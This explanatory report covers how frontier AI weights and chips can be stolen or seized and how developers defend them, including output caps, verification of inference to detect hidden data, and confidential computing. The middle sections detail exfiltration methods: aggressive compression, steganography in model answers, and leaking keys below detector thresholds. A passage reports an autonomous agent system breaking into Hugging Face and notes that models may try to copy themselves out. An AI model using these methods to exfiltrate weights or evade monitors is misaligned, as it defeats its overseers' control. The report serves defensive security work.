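# Protecting frontier AI model weights and chips from theft, seizure and uncooperative host states

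## What is being protected and who might take it

A frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, depends on its weights and on the chips that run it, and others could take either. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, stored in a file. The chips are accelerators built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Weights and chips need different protection because a thief can copy weights over a network without depriving the owner of them, whereas someone who wants the chips must physically remove them or take control of them where they are. Those who might try to take them range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states.

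### Weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, step by step, to improve the model's output. Running the model means using those numbers to do arithmetic on a prompt. The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1 terabyte at one byte each, with some loss of precision. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, also puts frontier models in the terabytes. Much later work on the subject takes its vocabulary from this report. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive but are large enough to stand out in network traffic, and RAND counts the file's size as an advantage for the defender.

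Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and estimates that generating a thousand tokens, roughly 750 words, costs less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training, data collection and research, and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of operations into which the weights fit. Keeping the architecture secret gives little protection, because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

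After a break-in, a company can make stolen passwords and keys worthless by replacing them, but it cannot recall or disable stolen model weights. The copy works as well as the original for as long as somebody keeps it. The developer can only respond by building a better model than the one that was stolen.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves behind most of the safeguards that the developer put around the model. Filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts depend on the model running on the developer's own servers, so they don't cover a copy on the thief's hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could ban users who had turned its model Claude toward work that might support biological weapons because the model ran on a system the company controlled. Other safeguards, such as training to refuse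 dangerous requests, are part of the weights and travel with them, but the holder can remove them. According to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarizes, fine-tuning (a short further round of training), merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says such fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training the same model. All three sources are about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same mechanics apply to stolen weights.

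A thief who copies a model's weights does not get later improvements to the model. Without a large stock of accelerators, the thief can also run only a few instances at a time. This is a serious constraint for a state that wants to use the model across its economy, but it matters little to someone who wants help with one weapon.

### Chips

Accelerators are like ordinary property in that a thief who takes a chip deprives its owner of it, and the owner will notice. They are hard to hide in large numbers because a frontier-scale data center needs a large building, a heavy grid connection and a great deal of cooling. Unlike a copied file, stolen chips also need continuing support, since failed units must be replaced and the maker's software needs updating. A chip maker or its home state may therefore keep some hold over seized hardware.

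In one respect, chips are harder to protect than weights, because they are useful without the developer's weights. If a government takes over a data center and the developer erases every weight file in time, the government still has the computing power. It can load an open-weight model the same day, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News reports that Moonshot ranks Kimi K3 behind the best American models overall but claims frontier-level performance in some categories. The government could also train its own model.

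### Five kinds of loss

Copying is the loss that most people have in mind. The owner keeps everything, the thief gains everything, and possibly nobody finds out.

An employee with valid access can misuse the model without moving the weights file, by running it for a purpose the developer forbids, switching off its monitoring, or altering its behavior. A cap on outgoing data helps against copying but does little to prevent this kind of misuse, since the answer to a dangerous question may be only a few kilobytes long.

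Physical removal means taking drives or chips from the data center or on the way there. Chip smuggling is the usual form. If the owner has encrypted the drives well, the thief gets the hardware but not the model.

Seizure in place differs from theft because the attacker gets the building with the machines running, the staff inside and perhaps the decryption keys in memory. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among the ways to reach model weights. A host state, meaning the state where the assets are located, may be able to seize them by decree alone.

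Finally, destruction or denial of access deprives the owner of the weights or chips, but no one else necessarily gains them. An attacker might cut a power line, delete a key or fire a missile, as in the attacks on data centers in the Gulf. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, notes that states have reason both to acquire the most advanced models and to stop rivals from acquiring them.

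Defenses against one of these losses can increase the risk of another. Backup copies in several places protect against destruction, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one of the ways attackers get in. A key that nobody can recover helps against theft, but a developer that loses it also loses its model. RAND accepts that trade-off at its top level of protection, where security ranks well above availability. Whoever can remotely disable a stolen chip can also disable a lawfully owned one. Calling an AI system "secure" therefore means little without specifying which loss it is protected against and who might cause that loss.

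### Attackers and defenses on one scale

The common reference for classifying attackers is a pair of scales from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. It then sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attackers it should stop.

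| Grade | Attackers (OC) | Defense (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: roughly one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, no prior access | Likely thwarts most such efforts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | Likely thwarts syndicates and insiders |
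| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions; the top states can mount more than 100 a year | Likely thwarts most such operations |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

Attacker capability rises steeply across the levels. Thiergart and colleagues describe the top attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation and draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. That is a thousand times the people and a hundred thousand times the money of an OC2 attack. The assurance in the right-hand column also weakens at the last level, from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed", and even "likely" is imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review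 of developers' safety policies, fairly criticizes RAND for quantifying the attacker's resources but not the probability of stopping the attack.

The scales are based on a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories apply to any company's network: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several reported cases that are not public. The researchers then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic protection.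 They judged eight vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against those eight. Spending more on other defenses won't close the gap, because different categories often give attackers separate ways to reach the same file.

It is unclear how far to trust the upper end of the scale. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but disagreed more about the strongest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND's scores roughly represent the center of these opinions, so they are reasonable to publish but unreliable as measurements.

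The scale also has limitations. It puts budget, skill and access on a single line, so a disgruntled employee gets the same grade as a criminal syndicate. RAND concedes that the grade is mixed, and groups the two because robust defense against either costs about the same. A more serious limitation for chips is that RAND built the scale around stealthy theft of weights, mostly by a foreign state. It warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, but it has no grade for a host state that sends police to seize weights or chips. It also has no grade for an AI system as the attacker. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). CBS News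 attributes the attack to agents of OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues do count models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, but their draft leaves the specific countermeasures to later versions.

Even so, the scales have no real competitor. Thiergart and colleagues took the term SL5 and its meaning from RAND in their March 2026 draft. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) sets out the same five attacker grades as RAND and finds other work on adversaries scattered.

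### The public record

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were a Meta language model, leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. As for theft by outside attackers, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

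A later incident at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, comes close. The company discovered a breach on October 6, 2026. Later that month, intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider, Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Reports differ on what was taken. Greig mentions billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, mentions "incomplete AI models" from a limited number of accounts, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, says much the same. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the company itself listed model weights among the compromised data. If so, criminals have reached somebody's weights,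 but none of these reports identifies them as a frontier developer's. Fireworks deals largely in open models, so the stolen weights may have been customers' own variants. The company blamed a financially motivated group of the kind that steals access to AI models to use or resell it.

Developers often report distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of theirs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted in this way from American models. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors, although it gives the rival an imitation of the model rather than the weights themselves. Only a few cases of weight theft by malicious actors are known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters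 story about letters that Congressman Ro Khanna sent to five American developers around the end of September 2026. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights, which suggests that Congress did not have it.

The short list of known cases is weak evidence that little has happened. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing. Intrusions by skilled groups mostly go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Some of what the public knows about the Fireworks breach comes from notices that Uber filed with state attorneys general because thieves had taken its drivers' personal data. A theft of weights alone would not trigger such a notice. If a rival's model turns out suspiciously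 similar, distillation also offers an innocent-looking, or at least less alarming, explanation.

The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against theft by some kinds of attacker than by others. Suppose we start with even odds that a certain kind of attacker has stolen a frontier model. If such a theft would become public nine times in ten, the absence of reports lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it would become public one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but criminals who want to sell or publish a model are probably close to the first case, and a state service that wants to use it quietly is probably close to the second.

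## How weights could leave a data center, and how limits on outgoing data work

A thief who copies a model's weights over a network has to push a very large file through the data center's connection to the outside. The time this takes follows from three quantities:

transfer time = file size ÷ (compression ratio × usable outbound rate)

The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so at a ratio of 8 the thief sends one eighth as much data. The usable outbound rate is the fastest the thief can send data out without hitting a limit or setting off an alarm.

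At 1 gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, the 2-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model can leave a data center in about 4.4 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, the transfer takes about 231 days. If the thief first compresses the file eightfold, it takes about 29 days at the same rate.

These differences matter because defenders need time to notice a theft and because models become outdated. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before any human can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team may interrupt, and leaks over months or years, after which the stolen model may no longer be worth having. An outbound limit is meant to make every possible theft take months or years. The limit has to apply to the total data sent from all sites that hold copies of the weights. If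 ten sites each hold the same weights and each may send 100 kilobytes per second, a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 23 days.

### The cap on a weight enclave

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds its network protection around the weight enclave, an isolated network in one building that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second.

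Most tools against data theft look for signs of it, such as odd traffic patterns, forbidden destinations or hidden content, and a skilled attacker can learn to avoid those signs. A rate cap limits all outgoing data equally, whether it is a legitimate answer or part of the weights, so a thief who controlled every computer in the enclave and fooled every monitor would still need the 231 days to get the weights out. The cap belongs in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues still call for monitoring and a running count of the bytes sent. The cap gives those measures time to work and limits the loss if they fail.

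The draft sets no figure for the cap and lists the thresholds among its open questions. The cap would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Under the draft's formula, keeping a thief from getting a 2-terabyte file out for one year, even after compressing it eightfold, requires a cap of about 8 kilobytes, or some 1,300 English words, per second. That rate is plenty for a research team reading results but very little for a public service.

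The draft states that this approach assumes the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately crosses the boundary, and it calls for other controls where they are not. The assumption is reasonable for the draft's main use case, a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research on a network with no outside connections. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, combining results before sending them, or removing the long "thinking" text that a model writes before its answer. It also suggests having the strongest model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

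### What strains the cap

A cap on outgoing data limits how many customers a service can have. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a user who only reads text receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second allows 288,000 users. If each also receives one image a day, it allows about 5,600. Half an hour of voice a day reduces that to about 285, and half an hour of video to seven. A service with 100 million text users sends 3 terabytes a day, more than the 2-terabyte weights file, so the draft's assumption fails at that scale even for text alone.

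As a partial remedy, Brown and colleagues propose keeping the language model on separate machines from those that assemble voice, images and video for the user. The link out of the language model then carries only text, so the developer can cap its traffic tightly. This helps if the language model passes written instructions to a separate image generator, but much less if a single model produces the images or speech itself, because that model's weights then sit behind a high-volume link.

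Long outputs use up the cap on outgoing data, just as additional users do. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses 21 times as much bandwidth as the answer alone would. The developer can avoid this by removing the reasoning before the output leaves the enclave, but then cannot inspect the reasoning outside it.

Training spread over several sites is harder still. Each site usually works on part of the data, and the sites repeatedly exchange updates roughly as large as the weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, a single exchange would take most of a year. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires anything above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in 12 hours averages 46 megabytes per second, over 400 times the cap, but a training run normally needs exchanges far more often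 than twice a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchange by courier as a speculative option for some reinforcement learning. They concede that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rule, which would be a serious problem for a developer that needs several sites to train its next model.

A cap also doesn't protect small secrets such as a 32-byte encryption key, which passes through any usable limit at once. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less well guarded needs to get only the key out. The 231-day calculation therefore holds only if the thief can't reach an encrypted copy stored where the cap doesn't apply.

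### How far a thief can shrink the file

Developers routinely compress models, but they need the compressed model to run quickly and well. Thieves don't, so they can compress the weights further, send out a badly damaged version, and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the file. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a list of typical patterns, and stored corrections for the remaining error. They then rebuilt the weights and briefly trained the model to repair the damage.

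The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, and allowed 1 billion tokens of repair training, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in the model's original training. The benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 56.5, and it scored 54.9 after being compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then repaired. A control model with random weights and the same repair training scored 25.6, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair.

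Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 bits against 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. In their abstract, they claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which their evaluations don't support. At 0.58 bits per parameter, about 28-fold compression, the small model dropped to 48.4. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, and still lost five points at 3 bits, which is only about fivefold compression. The two results are hard to compare because Qwen2-7B had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had. The most alarming figure, 160-fold for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, is based on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, and nobody ran full evaluations of the rebuilt model.

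Still, eightfold compression, as in the example above, lowered the small model's score by only one point. Larger models may well compress better, as the weight-matching results suggest, and a thief with a state's budget could spend far more on repair. Anyone setting a cap should therefore assume a ratio well above eight, and each doubling of the ratio halves the highest safe cap.

The same study offers a model of a whole theft. Its attacker has already taken over a server with unencrypted weights but cannot carry out a drive. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and sends them to user accounts under its own control. The number of days needed is

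T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction of it left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues set the size at 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each, which they treat as roughly GPT-4. They allow up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million users, and a hidden share of up to 10 percent. They set compression at 32-fold and daily detection at 0.1 percent. With the accounts and the hidden share at those maximum values, the formula gives:

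| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed: time, chance of success | Compressed 32-fold: time, chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and an image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| The same with 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |
| The same with 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

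Compression changes the outcome only in the text row. One image a day speeds up the theft more than 32-fold compression does, which is a strong reason to separate text from other media.

I would not rely on these percentages, because the daily chance of detection is a guess. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts the success rate for compressed text from 83 to 15 percent. The chance also stays the same however much the attacker sends, so in this model sending data faster carries no added risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they leave out the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's servers, which might give the attacker away. Their experiments also indicate that 32-fold compression would leave the thief with a noticeably worse model.

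The study also tests three defenses that alter the weights. In the first, the developer trains the model a little further with a penalty on correlations between rows of its weight matrices, because less regular numbers are harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, too little to change any of the times above.

The second defense changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. Some pairs of matrices in a language model affect the output only through their product, so the developer can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. Pieces stolen before and after a change then don't work together. Brown and colleagues broke this defense themselves by converting the pieces to a common form. They recovered a working version of one layer with little effort, though relearning the whole model at once was much harder.

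The third defense from Brown and colleagues, and the one they favor, is a forensic watermark. The developer adds a faint pattern to the weights that encodes when and where a copy was in use. Adding it takes a tenth of a second per layer, and the full 128-bit message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because the thief in the same study compresses the weights and then trains on a billion tokens. They also did not test deliberate removal. A watermark can help the owner trace a leak, but it does not prevent theft. To trace the leak, the owner must first get hold of the stolen weights, which may happen if a criminal publishes them but probably won't if an intelligence service keeps them.

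### Checking answers for hidden data

If a developer cannot cap a public service's traffic tightly enough, it can try to reduce the share of that traffic in which data can be hidden. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the server running the model, can alter every answer, and works with an outside accomplice who poses as a customer. Their defense relies on how little an uncompromised server's output can vary.

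A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random offset to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The offsets come from a seed, a starting number for the random generator, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token should have come next. The check proceeds as follows:

1. A separate gateway logs each prompt and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
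2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample from the log. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers it will pick.
3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer and computes the expected token at every position. It can do this in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer anew.
4. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it with that seed, and passes serious discrepancies to the security team.

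The sample can be small. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

However, even honest servers don't reproduce their answers perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which changes with the load on the server. When two tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can change which one is chosen. In a test with OpenAI's 4o-mini, Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers to one prompt with the same seed. In the tree formed by those answers, about 95 percent of the points had only one continuation. The verifier has to allow for variation at the other points, and an attacker can hide data there by choosing between tokens that the verifier would accept.

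The number of acceptable tokens at each position limits how much data an attacker can hide in the choice of tokens. A free choice among all tokens in the vocabulary carries about 16 bits, a choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, and a single acceptable token carries none. If 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the attacker can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average. An attacker who finds prompts where more positions allow more than one token can hide more. Rinberg and colleagues leave that possibility to later work.

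They measured the capacity on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the detector cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount. With a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

It is unclear how often the detector wrongly flags honest tokens, because the paper gives two different rates. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. A 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average at the higher rate, while about one such answer in twenty would contain any at the lower rate.

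The 200-fold figure also somewhat overstates the method's benefit if its baseline is an attacker who can send any token. Such an attacker would produce gibberish, which simpler filters catch. Compared with the hidden text that Brown and colleagues assume, which carries about 5 bits per word, the slowdown is closer to 50-fold. That would still stretch the 188 days for compressed text in the table above to more than 20 years. The experiments cover only text, so they don't show whether the method would slow theft through images, voice or video.

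A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), shows that detection depends heavily on how token scores are turned into an alarm, a step Rinberg and colleagues had left to each developer. When a single token in the worst category was enough to raise the alarm, the earlier detector flagged nearly every stream of honest answers and missed an attacker who did not know the seed. The false alarms are unsurprising, since a stream of 250 answers at 200 tokens each contains 50,000 tokens. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about five wrongly flagged tokens per stream.

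Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine evidence from many answers into a running score. They measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and use a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each answer by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ is a weight set beforehand from earlier answers. For honest answers this factor averages at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is 1 percent. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts or the serving software come to differ from those used to measure q.

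This test caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest stream. An attacker who knew the seed and altered only near-ties was harder to catch. The test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-32B, but never caught one of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model is a mixture of experts, which activates only part of its network for each token, and its honest answers varied more. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that results from four models are not enough to blame the design. But many large models share it, so whether it weakens the test should be settled before anyone relies on the test.

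At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the 2-terabyte file would take more than 60 trillion tokens even if it were compressed eightfold, so bulk theft is impractical. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Verification, like the cap, therefore doesn't prevent someone from leaking a key.

Rinberg and colleagues also exclude physical theft, developers' laptops and stolen backups from their analysis. They assume that no data leaves through side channels, such as response timing or power draw, although a corrupted server could encode data in the delays between tokens. The log, the seeds and the verification server must all be beyond the attacker's reach, which is hard to ensure when the attacker already controls the server next to them. The verification server also holds the weights, so it needs protection of its own. This is manageable because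 it has to send out little more than a verdict, so its outgoing data can be capped at a very low level.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, gets past both the cap and the verification server. Every answer is genuine, so a check for hidden data finds nothing wrong. The answers also fit under the cap, since a million of them at 2 kilobytes each total 2 gigabytes, which takes under six hours to send at 100 kilobytes per second. No cap on the transfer of weights can prevent distillation while the developer still sells access to the model.

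The available defenses restrict what each customer can learn. Rinberg and colleagues list limits on queries per user, identity checks for heavy users, and withholding the exact probabilities the model assigns to tokens. A rival can spread its queries over many accounts, and the restrictions also affect honest customers. The SL5 draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers to save bandwidth, which would also deny the rival some of the most useful training material.

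How much a rival gains from distillation is in dispute. Brown and colleagues report that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the original, which seems at odds with the House Homeland Security Committee's conclusion about Chinese developers. Both can be right, since a copy may fall well short of the original and still be better than anything the rival could have built alone. A developer can find suspicious accounts in its own logs and count their queries, but it is difficult to prove from outside that a rival trained on the answers, because that evidence is in the rival's training data.

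## Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from removing a server's drives or reading its memory. Encrypting the stored weights protects the copy on the drives, but memory is harder to protect because a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on encrypted numbers, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it cannot yet handle the scale and speed that AI models need. Whoever administers a server can therefore normally read the weights of any model running on it, so a developer that rents servers or installs its model in a customer's building has to trust the owner of the hardware.

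Confidential computing is meant to remove that need for trust. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), where it disables debugging tools and keeps memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. Many writers call this area a secure enclave. It is a region inside one machine, unlike the weight enclave in the SL5 draft, which is a whole isolated network.

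### From encrypted file to running model

The protection rests on a secret key that the chip maker builds into each chip, for instance by burning tiny fuses during manufacture. Software can have the chip sign statements with this key but cannot read it. The key and the circuits that guard it are the chip's root of trust, the part on which every later check depends. The weights then get from storage into use as follows:

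1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It encrypts that key in turn with a second one, which stays on a key server. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host machine starts the TEE and loads the program that will run the model. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the startup code, the operating system and the program. Any change to the software changes the hash.
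3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the public key. This is attestation, which can also help to establish where a chip is.
4. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hashes match software the developer has approved. If they do, it encrypts the data key with the program's public key and sends it over. Only the program can open it.
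5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link. The accelerator supplies an attestation of its own.
6. A user's prompt arrives encrypted. The program decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Attestation establishes which program is running, but a program with a flaw that writes the weights to disk would still pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. They also recommend a build process that gives identical results each time, so that each party can compile the program and compare its copy with the one in use. The program can be public because it contains no secrets and only loads and runs whatever model it receives. When the developer fixes a flaw, it must also withdraw approval from the old version, since an attacker could otherwise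 load that version, obtain a genuine attestation and exploit the flaw.

The location of the key server matters as much as the enclosure around the chip. The easiest place to put it is the developer's account with the cloud company that runs the model, but then the cloud company, or anyone who steals an administrator's login, can change the access rules and obtain the key. Keeping the key server on the developer's own premises avoids this, but the developer must then build and defend it. The developer must also verify attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task with its own pitfalls. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for this.

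However, keeping the key server in the TEE puts the key in the owner's building, so the developer can no longer refuse to release it if the owner is uncooperative. A key server elsewhere lets the developer refuse but can be attacked over the network. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, or by splitting the key among several holders.

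### Proprietary models on a customer's premises

NVIDIA now publishes a reference architecture, a standard blueprint, for running proprietary models in a customer's own data center. Customers usually want this because they have data they don't want to send to a developer's servers. Until now they could use an open-weight model, which protects their data, or a developer's online service, which protects the model. In NVIDIA's design, the developer delivers the model encrypted, and a key-release service releases the key once the customer's machines have passed attestation. The customer controls what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system logs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one version that the company tested on Dell servers with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP protected the processors, and software from the security company Fortanix checked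 attestations and released keys.

Confidential computing can make theft harder, but it can also make misuse easier to hide, because the developer in this arrangement cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers. The developer can build filters into the attested program, but nobody on its staff sees what the filters miss.

### What it costs in speed

Two studies measured how much confidential mode slows models down. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 accelerators. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, made the same comparison on a single H100, an older chip, rented from Google's cloud.

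| Study | Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15% |
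| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17% |

Wang and colleagues themselves give 17.7 and 21.1 percent for the H100, because they divide the speed gap by the slower, confidential speed. Their figures are the extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same traffic. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

The slowdown comes from communication, while the accelerator still does its arithmetic at full speed. Each command the processor sends to the accelerator passes through an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, generating one token for each of eight requests took 181 commands, and protection lengthened that step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one package, protection lengthened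 the step only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange data with one another over encrypted links, and packaging commands does not reduce that traffic.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, but their comparison is careful and includes unfavorable results. Untuned software on the B200 did worse than anything measured on the H100, so the gap between the two studies doesn't necessarily mean that the newer chip is better. Neither study covers a model spread over several servers, which is how developers run some of their largest models. Within a single server, the slowdown is now a weak reason to leave weights unprotected.

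### Where the protection stops

Neither study tested whether the protection holds. Thiergart and colleagues find that it falls short of what SL5 requires. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the TEE on the main processor controls which memory the host can read and which code may run, so an attacker who breaks that TEE also gets past the accelerator's protection. Under the draft standard, accelerators would enforce both controls themselves and keep their keys in storage the host cannot reach. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not require trusting the processor, but no accelerator on the market meets all their requirements. They also warn that an attacker might leak weights by chaining together approved operations that are harmless individually. The draft's possible remedies are to have the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or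 to have the developer allow only larger, merged operations that it has verified do not leak data, alone or in combination. Merging operations needs no help from the chip maker but may make the developer's software more complex.

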